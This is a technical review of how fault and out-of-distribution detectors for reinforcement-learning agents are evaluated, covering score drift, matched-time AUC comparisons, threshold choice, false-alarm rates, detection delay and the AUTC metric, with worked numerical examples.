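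DEXTER+C has weaknesses of its own. It subtracts the average clean score from each new score but uses no slack, so any upward trend in the scores builds up in the running total. The researchers aimed for false alarms in 1% of clean episodes and set the threshold from the highest totals in held-out clean episodes. But in the published procedure, the total can fall below zero during calibration, whereas in deployment it is reset to zero instead. The same scores therefore often give a higher total in deployment, and never a lower one. For long runs of independent scores, this would roughly double the false alarm rate, to about 2%.

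### Two features instead of 794

In October 2025, Aljaafari and colleagues replaced DEXTER's 794 features with two and kept the rest of the design. One feature of their detector, DEEDEE, is the mean of the ten values in the window. The other measures how closely the latest value x_w resembles the earlier ones:

s · exp(−d / σ²), where d = Σᵢ (x_w − xᵢ)²

In this formula, s and σ are settings that scale the result. A window of constant readings has d = 0 and the highest possible value, s. A window that swings between 1 and −1 has the same mean, zero, but a much larger d, so the second feature distinguishes the two.

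Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE can detect correlated noise when neither feature measures correlation. The averaging calculation above gives part of the answer. The mean of ten independent noise values, each with standard deviation σ_n, has a standard deviation of 0.32σ_n. If 95% of each value carries over from the previous one and the overall size of the noise stays the same, the standard deviation of the mean rises to 0.92σ_n because the values cancel less. With a two-step dependence it is 0.68σ_n. Window means that were rare in training therefore become common.

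With 45 episodes of 100 steps on Pusher, DEEDEE trained in 2.17 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM. This is about 550 times faster than DEXTER, close to the 600-fold reduction that Aljaafari and colleagues claim.

Their headline gain of 5 percentage points "in accuracy" is narrower than it sounds. It matches the average difference in AUC between DEEDEE and DEXTER on the ARNO sensor faults alone:

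| Tests | DEEDEE | DEXTER | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARNO, 12 cases | 0.855 | 0.806 | +0.049 |
| ARNS, 12 cases | 0.791 | 0.697 | +0.094 |
| Action and physics faults, 20 cases | 0.761 | 0.789 | −0.028 |

DEEDEE did slightly worse than DEXTER on the action and physics faults, which are closest to a change in gravity or motor strength. Part of that deficit may come from a copying error. The table gives DEXTER 0.85 and 0.88 for altered body mass on Reacher. These are exactly its scores on Pusher, and Nasvytis and colleagues had reported 0.71 and 0.73 for Reacher. Using the original figures halves the deficit. For severe faults on Reacher, PEDM still scores much higher than DEEDEE, at 0.89 against 0.68.

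DEXTER's ARNO and ARNS scores are identical to those in the earlier paper, which suggests that Aljaafari and colleagues reused them. If so, some of the difference could come from new policies and random seeds.

Another doubt is whether the detectors were trained only on normal data. Aljaafari and colleagues describe inserting a fault into each episode, then say they trained all detectors on episodes "generated according to this procedure". Taken literally, this means that the training episodes contained faults and the detectors partly learned to treat faulty windows as normal. That would probably lower the AUCs, and the test would no longer measure what a detector can do with clean data alone. The wording may just be loose, since the study follows Nasvytis and colleagues, who fitted DEXTER to normal data. It is also unclear whether the 100 episodes used to tune σ contained faults. If they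 did, DEEDEE was tuned using information that the operator of a new system would lack.

DEEDEE's scores also change little with the strength of a fault. In seven of the ten pairs of minor and severe faults, the two AUCs are the same to two decimal places. A detector that responded to the physics should detect a 1% change less reliably than a severe one. These AUCs are therefore poor evidence that two simple features can detect changed dynamics, although the ARNO and ARNS results show that the features respond to correlated noise.

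### The 2026 re-test

The irreversibility study by Mittag and colleagues, published in November 2026, included DEXTER but not DEEDEE. It compares scores with those from the same time steps of clean episodes, which removes the effect of drift that occurs in every episode. Over six environments and four faults, most of them sensor faults, the average AUC was 0.905 for DEXTER and 0.917 for PEDM. DEXTER had the higher AUC on LunarLander and Breakout and the lower AUC on the other four environments. DEXTER's large lead on correlated noise did not extend to this broader set of faults.

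A simpler window detector, which uses only averages, spreads and step-to-step differences, scored 0.898. The detector with hundreds more features and a separate forest for each number scored only 0.007 higher. This supports the idea behind DEEDEE that a few features can provide most of the detection performance, but it doesn't test DEEDEE itself.

When Mittag and colleagues changed the dynamics by scaling every change in the state, neither approach won everywhere:

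| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple window features | 0.723 | 0.621 | 0.917 |
| DEXTER | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.874 |
| PEDM | 0.790 | 0.948 | 0.727 |

PEDM was much better than the window methods on Acrobot, whose state is six physical measurements, but worse on Breakout, whose input is several video frames compressed into 128 numbers. A forward model may predict those numbers poorly, but a fault can still clearly change their recent averages.

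The first alarm came an average of 46 steps after onset with DEXTER, 12.5 with PEDM and 132 with DEXTER+C. DEXTER and DEXTER+C set their thresholds differently, so the longer delay with DEXTER+C is not clear evidence that accumulation made detection worse. DEXTER flags about 5% of clean steps, and random alarms at that rate would produce one within about 20 steps of any onset. DEXTER+C bases its threshold on the highest total in each clean episode, which reduces false alarms but delays real ones.

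Computing time is a clearer drawback. DEXTER took a median of 18 milliseconds to score one step, with a range of 4 to 117 that depended mainly on how many numbers the state contained. A controller that issues 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds for each. The simple window detector took 0.014 milliseconds, PEDM took 0.22, and ACTI, the calibrated detector that compares forward and backward predictions, took 0.0017. Fitting DEXTER took between 2 and 100 minutes.

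ACTI shows what plain averaging adds to a forward model. For faults of moderate strength, lengthening the window from 1 step to 20 raised the AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 and the average delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. If the scores had been independent and Gaussian, averaging 20 of them would have raised the AUC almost to 1. Under the same assumptions, averaging fewer than two steps would have produced the gain observed. The comparison is rough because the AUCs are averages over several environments and faults, but it suggests that correlation between steps limits the benefit of averaging. Whether the gain justifies four more steps of delay depends on how quickly the fault could do damage.

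The gain of 0.040 from averaging is almost as large as ACTI's overall lead of 0.041 over PEDM, whose score uses a single step. The two figures cover slightly different sets of fault strengths, so we can't conclude from them that averaging explains the whole lead. Researchers would need to average both detectors' scores over the same window to find out which model predicts the physics better.

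## Can the choice of comparison raise or lower the AUC by itself?

Many detectors give scores that change over an episode even when nothing goes wrong. For example, a forward model may predict a lander's descent well and its touchdown badly, so its errors grow towards the end of every flight. This trend is called score drift. In most tests, the fault begins partway through an episode and lasts until the end, so the OOD steps come later than the clean steps of the same episode. A detector whose scores rise with time can then have a high AUC even if it doesn't respond to the fault.

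### A rising score and a harmless fault

Suppose a detector gives the eight steps of a clean episode the scores 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5 and 4. A researcher repeats the episode and weakens one of the lander's engines after the fourth step. The policy never fires that engine again, so the fault has no effect and the scores stay the same. A within-episode comparison compares the last four scores with the first four. The later score is higher in 15 of the 16 pairs and equal in the other, so the AUC is 15.5/16, or 0.969.

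If a fault had a large effect and raised each of the last four scores by 1.5, its within-episode AUC would be 1. That is only 0.031 higher than the within-episode AUC for a fault with no effect.

In the extreme case, a detector that ignored the agent and returned only the time-step number would have an AUC of 1 in every episode, because the OOD steps come after the clean ones. This remains true when the onset is drawn at random, as Danesh and Fern did, and as Haider and colleagues did. Even if the steps of many such episodes were pooled into one ranking, the detector would have an AUC of about 0.83.

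A similar problem affects older collections of machine readings. Many recordings stop when the machine breaks, so the anomalies cluster near the end, which *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) calls "run-to-failure bias". In one Yahoo collection, a program that labelled the last point as the anomaly would have had an excellent chance of being right.

Statisticians treat this as a problem of covariates, which are variables that affect a test's result but aren't what the test is meant to detect. If a blood marker rises with age and the patients are older than the healthy volunteers, part of the marker's AUC comes from age. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) gives examples in which ignoring a covariate makes a test look better or worse than it is. The time step in an agent's episode is a covariate, and it differs between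 the two groups in every within-episode comparison.

### Invented faults in clean episodes

*OOD-RL-Bench*, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, includes a direct test for score drift. The published results come from a single LunarLander policy, trained until it landed reliably. The researchers fitted eight detectors on 30 clean episodes of up to 500 steps, then tested them on 20 episodes for each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166.

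They applied five of the faults to finished recordings:

- random noise in every reading
- readings set to zero at random
- readings shuffled in time
- a sudden shift in the level and spread of all readings
- readings that arrive up to ten steps late

They applied the other four during the flight:

- an engine control that repeats an old action
- a constant that multiplies every change in the state
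- the same multiplication, but only when the agent commands the main engine
- a multiplication that builds up over 200 steps

A severity setting between 0 and 1 controls the strength of each fault. At a severity of 0.8, for example, the constant multiplier is 2.2, so each step moves the lander more than twice as far as normal.

To measure drift, Mittag and colleagues scored clean episodes and labelled every step from 166 onwards "OOD", although nothing had changed. Without drift, a detector's AUC on these invented labels should be about 0.5. The table gives the results beside each detector's average AUC for the nine real faults, which uses the corrected comparison described below:

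| Detector | Invented labels, clean episodes | Real faults, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.812 | 0.539 |
| PEDM | 0.66–0.68 | 0.874 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.66–0.68 | 0.720 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.66–0.68 | 0.649 |
| Time-series features | 0.642 | 0.839 |
| CUSUM | 0.637 | 0.495 |
| Autoencoder | 0.457 | 0.705 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.376 | 0.730 |

Lyapunov divergence finds the clean stretch of observations nearest to a new stretch and scores how fast the two separate. With no fault to detect, it still reached an AUC of 0.812, which would count as "good" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale. Scores from PEDM, the ensemble of forward models, also drifted upwards, but less. The kernel density scores drifted downwards, so a within-episode comparison would make that detector look worse than it is.

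The AUC on invented labels also varied from one clean episode to the next, with standard deviations between 0.12 and 0.26. If the 500 scores in an episode were independent and had no trend, the standard deviation would be about 0.03. A within-episode AUC from one or two runs can therefore be far from 0.5 even when there is no fault.

### Comparing the same time steps

The remedy in *OOD-RL-Bench* is to take the clean scores from a different episode but from the same time steps. For a fault applied during the flight, the matched-time comparison works as follows:

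1. Run the policy from a chosen random seed without a fault, and record the episode.
2. Run it again from the same seed, and switch on the fault at step 166. The two episodes are twins up to that point.
3. Score both episodes with the same detector.
4. Take the 334 scores from step 166 onwards in the faulty episode as the OOD group, and the 334 scores from the same steps of the clean twin as the in-distribution group.
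5. Compute the AUC from all pairs between the two groups, and average it over the 20 test episodes.

For a fault in the recorded readings, the researchers corrupt a copy of the clean recording instead of flying again. They don't use the scores from before step 166 in either case.

In the eight-step example, the harmless fault leaves the last four scores at 4, 3, 5 and 4, the same as in the clean twin, so the matched AUC is 0.5. The fault that adds 1.5 raises them to 5.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 5.5. These exceed the clean scores in 15 of 16 pairs, so the matched AUC is 0.938.

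The correction had a large effect on the published averages. With the within-episode comparison, Lyapunov divergence had an average AUC of 0.901 over the nine faults, which made it look about as good as PEDM, at 0.935. With matched times, the average for Lyapunov divergence fell to 0.539, which is barely better than guessing, while PEDM's fell to 0.874.

A matched AUC can still be too low, because it compares scores from different time steps. Suppose a weaker fault adds 0.5 to each of the last four scores, making them 4.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 4.5. Each is higher than the clean score at its own time step. But the AUC also compares the faulty score of 3.5 at time step 6 with the clean score of 5 at time step 7, and it comes to only 11/16, or 0.69. Drift after the onset acts as extra noise and hides part of the fault's effect. Statisticians avoid this with a covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which averages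 the separate curves for each value of the covariate. *ROCnReg* (2020), a guide to software for such curves, explains that the adjusted curve uses a different threshold for each value, chosen so that the false-positive rate is the same everywhere. For an agent, this would require a separate threshold for each time step, and many clean and faulty episodes to estimate each curve.

Mittag and colleagues also checked, in their irreversibility study, that matching does not remove the real signal along with the drift. They divided each faulty episode and its clean twin into blocks of 25 steps, and swapped the "clean" and "OOD" labels within randomly chosen blocks. If the fault had no effect on the scores, these swaps should not systematically change the AUC. Across 1,000 rounds of swapping, the true labels gave a significantly higher AUC than the shuffled ones for all 15 detectors. Swapping whole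 blocks keeps neighbouring steps together, so the test does not treat them as independent. The result shows that every detector responded to the faults, but not that the response was large enough to be useful.

### Why not just subtract the drift?

A simpler correction would keep the within-episode comparison and subtract the AUC that the detector gets on invented labels. Mittag and colleagues give this formula:

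adjusted AUC = raw AUC − null AUC + 0.5

The raw AUC comes from the within-episode comparison, and the null AUC comes from clean episodes with invented labels. The adjusted value is clipped to the range 0 to 1. For the harmless fault in the eight-step example, both AUCs are 0.969, so the adjusted value is the correct 0.5.

The formula works badly for faults that do have an effect, because no AUC can exceed 1. Lyapunov divergence, with a null AUC of 0.812, would have an adjusted AUC of 0.688 (1 − 0.812 + 0.5) even if it separated faulty steps from clean ones perfectly. For kernel density estimation, whose null AUC is 0.376, any raw AUC above 0.876 would count as perfect. An adjusted AUC of 0.68 could therefore mean near-perfect detection by one method and mediocre detection by another.

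The published averages show the same distortion. Subtraction gives Lyapunov divergence 0.589, above its matched AUC of 0.539, but gives PEDM about 0.77, well below its matched AUC of 0.874. Mittag and colleagues therefore use the adjusted value only to diagnose drift, and rank the detectors by their matched AUCs. A large gap between the raw and adjusted values is a sign that time may explain much of the result, but the adjusted value does not reliably estimate how well the detector works.

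### When the start of an episode looks strangest

Drift can also push an AUC below 0.5. The clearest published case is the set of minor faults in the study by Haider and colleagues, who changed a physical quantity or an action by 1% and compared steps before and after the change:

| Detector | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
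| Isolation forest | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, state only | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| PEDM | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The Gaussian and isolation-forest detectors give rare observations high scores. In CartPole and Pusher, the rarest observations come from the opening steps, before the agent settles into a stable position. The fault hardly moves the agent from that position, so the steps after onset look ordinary and score lower than the opening steps, which count as clean.

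HalfCheetah has no such resting position, and its episodes last 1,000 steps, compared with 200 in CartPole and 150 in Pusher. Any unusual opening therefore makes up a smaller share of its clean steps, and its AUCs stay close to 0.5.

PEDM is less affected because it scores the errors of a forward model, not how rare the state is. These errors were slightly higher at the start of an episode but otherwise stable. PEDM's AUCs near 0.5 mean it could not detect a 1% change, as the researchers had expected.

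A short calculation shows how long the opening phase has to be to produce an AUC as low as 0.23. Suppose every score in the opening phase exceeds every later score, and later scores are the same on average with or without the fault. Let f be the share of the episode that the opening phase takes up. If the onset is equally likely at any step and the researcher pools all episodes, the expected AUC is ½ − f(1 − f). Averaging the AUCs of separate episodes gives lower values:

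| Opening phase, share of episode | Pooled AUC | Average of episode AUCs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 0.19 |

With averaging, an opening phase of just over a fifth of the episode would be enough to produce an AUC of 0.23, but with pooling, the AUC could not fall below 0.25 in this simple model. Haider and colleagues appear to have pooled their steps, so the detectors' scores probably kept falling after the agent first settled. Their explanation is still the most plausible, but a brief opening phase alone would not account for the lowest values.

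The same bias affects the results for severe faults, where PEDM had its large lead. Because a 1% change is nearly the same as no change, the AUCs for minor faults can serve as rough null AUCs. If we subtract each null AUC's deviation from 0.5, the nearest-neighbour detector's AUC on CartPole rises from 0.49 to 0.72 and PEDM's falls from 0.96 to 0.91, so PEDM's lead shrinks from 0.47 to 0.19. On Pusher, the order reverses, with 0.86 for nearest neighbours and 0.77 for PEDM. This correction is too crude to show which detector is better on Pusher. PEDM's lead on CartPole looks real, but it is probably smaller than the published AUCs suggest.

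### A gain that shrank from 0.09 to 0.010

Drift can also distort a comparison between two versions of the same detector. In a pilot with one policy and a within-episode comparison, Mittag and colleagues found that giving a detector the agent's actions appeared to raise its AUC by 0.09. The gain shrank to 0.010 in their main study, which used matched times and ten policies in each environment.

The study's own drift test suggests that drift could produce this difference. The researchers again put invented labels on clean episodes, for 15 detectors. Eight separated the labels significantly, including PEDM and ACTI, the action-conditioned detector, but the version of ACTI without actions did not. If ACTI's clean scores rise over an episode and the other version's do not, the effect of the drift would look like a benefit of using actions in a within-episode comparison. But drift may not explain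 the whole difference, because the number of policies changed along with the comparison, and a single policy may have been unrepresentative.

ACTI's drift is surprising because ACTI already compares each value with the clean mean and standard deviation for the same time step. This calibration gives every time step the same mean and spread, but the shape of the distribution can still differ between steps. For instance, if touchdown occasionally produces a huge error, the standard deviation at that step is large and most ordinary errors there get a low score. The AUC depends on how the scores rank, so a difference in shape can be enough to produce drift.

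Both versions of DEXTER, the detector that extracts hundreds of features from each window, were among the seven that showed no significant drift. This makes drift a less likely explanation for DEXTER's similar AUCs for minor and severe faults in the study by Nasvytis and colleagues, but does not rule it out, because those faults were on CartPole and Reacher, which the 2026 study did not include. Ensemble disagreement also showed no significant drift here, although it had drifted on LunarLander in the benchmark paper. A drift test for one policy and environment is therefore weak evidence about others, and researchers have to repeat it for each new set-up.

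### What matching leaves in

A matched comparison removes the effect of the time step, but other differences between the two episodes can remain. A fault applied during the flight sends the lander along a different path from its twin. Suppose the clean lander touches down at step 250, while the faulty one stays in the air until step 400. Between step 166 and step 500, the clean lander is in flight for 25% of the steps and the faulty one for 70%. A detector that did not test the physics, and only gave each flight step a score of 1 and each step on the ground a score of 0, would have a matched AUC of about 0.72.

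Mittag and colleagues deliberately include these later consequences because they are part of a fault's effect in practice. But a high matched AUC does not show that a detector recognises changed dynamics. Kernel density estimation ranked first of the eight detectors for the stuck engine because the lander soon reached unusual positions, and the researchers warn against treating this ranking as evidence that the detector identifies engine faults.

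Matching also requires a simulator. A researcher can restart a simulated lander from the same seed, but can't rerun a real robot without the fault while keeping everything else, such as the wind and joint wear, exactly the same. With real equipment, the nearest substitute is a set of clean runs from similar starting conditions. Those runs differ from the faulty one in more than the fault, so the researcher needs more of them to get an equally precise answer.

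An operator has no matching fault-free run for comparison while the agent is running, and a single fixed threshold does not adjust for drift. In the eight-step example, a threshold of 4.5 detects all four steps of the fault that adds 1.5 to the later scores. If the same fault occurred during the first four steps instead, the scores would be 3.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 3.5, and only one would reach the threshold. The matched AUC of 0.938 for the later steps does not reflect this difference in detection.

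Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, faced the same difficulty with an agent's rewards, which are neither independent nor identically distributed within an episode. They designed a test for falling rewards that allows for this, and it was often far more powerful than standard tests. Detectors can likewise compare each score with what is normal at that point in a clean episode. When Mittag and colleagues used 20 clean episodes to calibrate ACTI separately for each time step, its matched AUC was 0.009 higher than with a single overall calibration, and the first alarm came about 16 steps sooner.

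Researchers who monitor robots for failures apply the same idea to the alarm threshold. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), the threshold at each time step is the average score of successful runs at that step plus a margin that also varies with time. The margin keeps the chance of any false alarm during a successful run below a level the operator chooses, provided new successful runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies this method to robots controlled by a network that takes images and written instructions as input.

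Such thresholds rely on the agent doing the same things at the same times in every episode. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), one detector was more accurate with them than with a constant threshold, partly because they were more sensitive to events such as a failed grasp. But they also raised more false alarms when the robot did parts of its task in a different order or at a different speed. A lander that touches down 50 steps later than usual could set off the same kind of false alarm, because the threshold would already be set for the low scores of a craft at rest while the detector was still scoring a normal descent.

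## Does a high AUC mean the alarm will work in deployment?

The AUC combines the results at every threshold, but a deployed detector uses only one, which its operator has to choose without any examples of the coming fault. Even an AUC of 1 shows only that a good threshold exists. If all clean scores lie between 1 and 2 and all faulty scores lie between 2.1 and 3, the AUC is 1, and a threshold of 2.05 separates them perfectly. But a threshold of 3.5 would miss every faulty step, and a threshold of 0.5 would raise an alarm on every clean one.

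### Setting the threshold from clean data

Haider and colleagues compared three threshold rules for PEDM, their ensemble of forward models. They scored five clean episodes that they had kept out of training, and placed the threshold at the mean score, at the highest score, or at 1.5 times the highest. They then measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for severe faults:

| Threshold | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
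|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean clean score | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Highest clean score | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 × highest clean score | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

PEDM's AUC was 0.96 on CartPole and 0.93 on HalfCheetah, so the AUCs don't show that the two tasks need different threshold rules. Setting the threshold at the highest clean score worked well on CartPole and badly on HalfCheetah, while using the mean worked badly on CartPole and well on HalfCheetah. With the wrong rule, despite its high AUC, PEDM had about the same F1 score as a detector that flags every step, which would score about 0.67 if the researchers pooled all steps or 0.61 if they averaged over episodes.

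Lowering a threshold cannot reduce recall, so the mean's poor result on CartPole must come from false alarms. On HalfCheetah, the detector misses faults because the highest clean score is above many of the faulty ones. Haider and colleagues attribute this to the amount of validation data, since a larger sample contains more peaks and the highest one makes the threshold too strict. HalfCheetah's episodes are longer, so five of them give 5,000 clean scores, compared with 1,000 for CartPole and 750 each for Pusher and Reacher.

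If clean steps are exchangeable, a new one exceeds the highest of n earlier scores with probability 1/(n + 1), which supports this explanation. A threshold set at the highest earlier score therefore flags about one clean step in 1,000 on CartPole but only one in 5,000 on HalfCheetah. The amount of data is probably only part of the explanation, because if the scores were Gaussian, the expected maximum would rise only from 3.2 to 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. HalfCheetah's clean errors probably also have a long tail, perhaps from moments when a foot hits the ground.

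A percentile threshold avoids the dependence on sample size. In their irreversibility study, Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores from 20 clean episodes. On new clean episodes from the same policy, detectors with these thresholds flagged 4.7% to 5.1% of steps, close to the intended 5%. Clean data can therefore be used to set the false-alarm rate quite accurately, as long as normal operation stays the same, but can't be used to estimate how many faulty steps the threshold will miss.

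### The false-positive rate at 95% detection

Many papers report the false-positive rate at 95% detection along with the AUC. Researchers lower the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the OOD steps, then measure the share of clean steps that it also flags. This rate is 0 for a perfect detector and about 0.95 for a useless one, which flags clean and OOD steps equally often.

In the earlier eight-step example, the clean scores were 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the OOD scores were 4, 5, 7 and 8. Catching at least 95% of the four OOD steps means catching all four, so the threshold has to be 4. That threshold also flags the clean step that scored 6, which is one of four clean steps, so the false-positive rate is 0.25.

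In their benchmark paper, Mittag and colleagues report this rate for the LunarLander faults, using clean scores from the same time steps. The table gives the results for the detector with the highest AUC on each fault, along with the average delay before its first alarm:

| Fault | Detector | AUC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime switch | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0 |
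| Scaled dynamics | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297 |
| Stuck engine control | Kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45 |
| Gradual drift in dynamics | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 | 323 |
| Scaling on main-engine steps only | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334 |

The stuck engine and the scaled dynamics have almost the same AUC, but the false-positive rate is three times higher for the stuck engine. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, the two AUCs would correspond to false-positive rates of 0.37 and 0.34. The real distributions must have different shapes, which the AUC does not show.

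One possible reason is that a stuck engine takes time to push the lander into unusual positions. Suppose the first 40 of the 334 faulty steps look exactly like clean ones, and the other 294 score higher than every clean step. The AUC is then 0.94. Flagging 95% of the faulty steps means flagging at least 318, including at least 24 (60%) of the 40 that look clean. A threshold low enough to do that will also flag about 60% of the clean steps.

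The same example shows why this metric can be too harsh on a detector of lasting faults. A threshold just above the highest clean score would raise the alarm at the 41st faulty step, with no false alarms. That may be good enough for an operator who needs only one alarm per fault. The F1 score has the same drawback, since it also penalises every missed step.

The false-alarm rate at 95% detection measures how many false alarms would come with that level of detection if someone could find the right threshold. The researchers find the threshold from the scores of the faulty episodes, which the operator of a deployed detector does not have, so the rate does not predict false alarms in deployment either.

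The false-positive rate at 95% detection reveals differences that look small in the AUC. When Mittag and colleagues reduced the severity of the scaled dynamics from 0.8 to 0.4, PEDM's AUC fell from 0.927 to 0.826, but its false-positive rate more than doubled, from 0.170 to 0.397.

### How soon does the alarm sound?

Detection delay is the number of steps between the onset of a fault and the first alarm. PEDM had an AUC of 0.927 for scaled dynamics, but it took an average of 297 steps to raise an alarm, and the faulty part of each episode lasts only 334 steps.

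Mittag and colleagues count an episode without an alarm as a delay of 334 steps, so the average mixes late alarms with missed faults. PEDM's average of 297 could mean that it missed the fault in about 18 of the 20 episodes and caught it immediately in the others, or that it caught the fault in all 20, but nearly 300 steps late. Reporting the share of episodes with an alarm, and the delay in those episodes alone, would distinguish the two. For scaling on main-engine steps only, the average is the full 334 steps, so PEDM never raised an alarm.

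PEDM raised the alarm late because its threshold was the highest score in held-out clean data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. Many of PEDM's faulty scores were higher than the clean scores from the same time steps but below that threshold. Over all nine faults, PEDM had the highest average AUC of the eight detectors and the longest average delay, at 272 steps. A detector using simple time-series features had an AUC of 0.899 on scaled dynamics, slightly lower than PEDM's, and raised the alarm after 27 steps. The two detectors used different threshold rules, so this comparison does not show which one's scores give earlier evidence of a fault.

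In the irreversibility study, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile, and its average delay was only 12.5 steps. They tested sensor noise, sensor dropout, a regime switch and a stuck motor in six environments, but not scaled dynamics, so the drop from 297 to 12.5 steps does not directly measure the threshold's effect. However, the benchmark paper had also tested these four kinds of fault on LunarLander, where PEDM's average delay was at least 115 steps for each. The choice of faults alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

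The lower threshold also causes more false alarms. PEDM flagged 4.9% of clean steps in the later study, and random alarms at that rate would have an average delay of about 19 steps. PEDM's delay of 12.5 steps is only about 6.5 steps shorter. This comparison is rough because real false alarms tend to come in clusters, which would make a useless detector slower than 19 steps.

The published delay also excludes alarms before the onset, because it is measured from the onset to the first alarm after it. In a LunarLander episode with 166 clean steps before the fault, a detector that flags 5% of clean steps will flag about eight of them. An operator who stopped the craft at the first alarm would probably stop it before the fault.

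Danesh and Fern reported both detection delays and false-alarm rates in 2021 for alarms based on CUSUM, a running total of recent evidence. Averaged over their four prediction models, the delays were 4.9 to 6.5 steps for sensor faults and 5.3 to 7.5 steps for dynamics faults. These delays are short, but the detectors also raised alarms on 9% to 18% of clean steps, depending on the task. With dynamics faults on CartPole, the false-alarm rate was 18% and the average delay was 6.8 steps. Independent random alarms at that rate would have come sooner, after 4.6 steps on average.

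Danesh and Fern considered these rates far too high for practical use and called for an improvement of "orders of magnitude". They thought better CUSUM settings might help somewhat, but that solving the problem would probably take fundamentally different methods.

### Why most alarms may be false

What a 5% false-alarm rate means depends on whether it is measured per step or per episode. At 5% per step, a detector flags an average of 25 steps in a clean 500-step episode. Those flags could come in a single burst, which would interrupt the operator once, or as 25 separate interruptions. If false alarms were independent across steps, almost every clean episode would contain at least one. Limiting them to 5% of *episodes* would then require a per-step rate of about one in 10,000, roughly 500 times lower.

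Even 5% per episode can be too high when faults are rare. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is faulty, and the detector catches 95% of faulty episodes. In 100,000 episodes, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty episodes | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 clean episodes | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are genuine, or 1.9%. In general, if a share p of episodes is faulty, the detector catches a share d of them, and it raises a false alarm in a share f of clean episodes, then

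share of alarms that are genuine = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Catching every fault would raise the share of alarms that signal a real fault only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 0.1% of clean episodes would raise it to 49%. When faults are rare, an operator gains far more from fewer false alarms than from a few extra detections, and the AUC does not reflect this difference.

Setting such a strict threshold also takes a lot of clean data. If an operator uses the highest score from n clean episodes as the threshold, a new clean episode will trigger an alarm with probability 1/(n + 1), provided the episodes are exchangeable. With the five validation episodes of Haider and colleagues, about one clean episode in six would contain a false alarm, even though the same threshold flags very few individual steps. The 20 calibration episodes in the irreversibility study would give a rate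 of about one in 21. Reaching 0.1% would take 999 clean episodes, which are easy to collect in a simulator but could take months with a real machine.

A detector can be worth using even when most of its alarms are false. The example above has about 53 false alarms for each genuine one, so stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if the damage prevented by a genuine alarm is worse than about 53 needless stops. That may be true of a robot that could injure someone, but not of one that might drop a parcel. The calculation also assumes that people keep responding to alarms, and Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can teach operators to ignore a detector.

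### A metric built on thresholds

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), a single number that reflects how hard it is to choose a threshold. They argue that a wide gap between clean and OOD scores is valuable because it leaves room for error in the threshold, and that the AUC does not measure the gap's size.

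The method needs scores between 0 and 1. For every threshold in that range, it plots the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate, which is the share of OOD examples that the detector misses. The AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (area under false-positive curve + area under false-negative curve) / 2

A lower AUTC is better. An AUTC of 0 means that every clean score is 0 and every OOD score is 1, while random scores give 0.5.

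The formula has a simpler form. The area under the false-positive curve is equal to the mean clean score, and the area under the false-negative curve is 1 minus the mean OOD score. Therefore

AUTC = ½ − ½ (mean OOD score − mean clean score)

If we divide the eight scores from the earlier example by 10, the mean is 0.3 for clean steps and 0.6 for OOD steps. The AUTC is then 0.35.

This form shows that the metric depends on how the scores are scaled, which is its main weakness. Dividing by 100 instead of 10 changes the AUTC to 0.485, barely better than random, although the ranking and the AUC of 0.875 stay the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. This dependence on scaling is a serious problem for forward models because prediction errors have no natural upper limit. If researchers scale the errors by the largest one observed, a single extreme error can push every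 detector's AUTC towards 0.5.

The AUTC also depends only on the two means, so it does not measure how much the scores overlap. In their own tests, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two detectors, ODIN and SNGP. For ODIN they used a ready-made network for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and for SNGP they trained their own on the same photographs. They then tested both on pictures from other collections. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the familiar pictures:

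| OOD pictures | Detector | AUC | AUTC | Share missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects) | ODIN | 0.991 | 0.336 | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects) | SNGP | 0.974 | 0.264 | 14.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ODIN | 0.899 | 0.404 | 50.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | SNGP | 0.991 | 0.183 | 5.0% |

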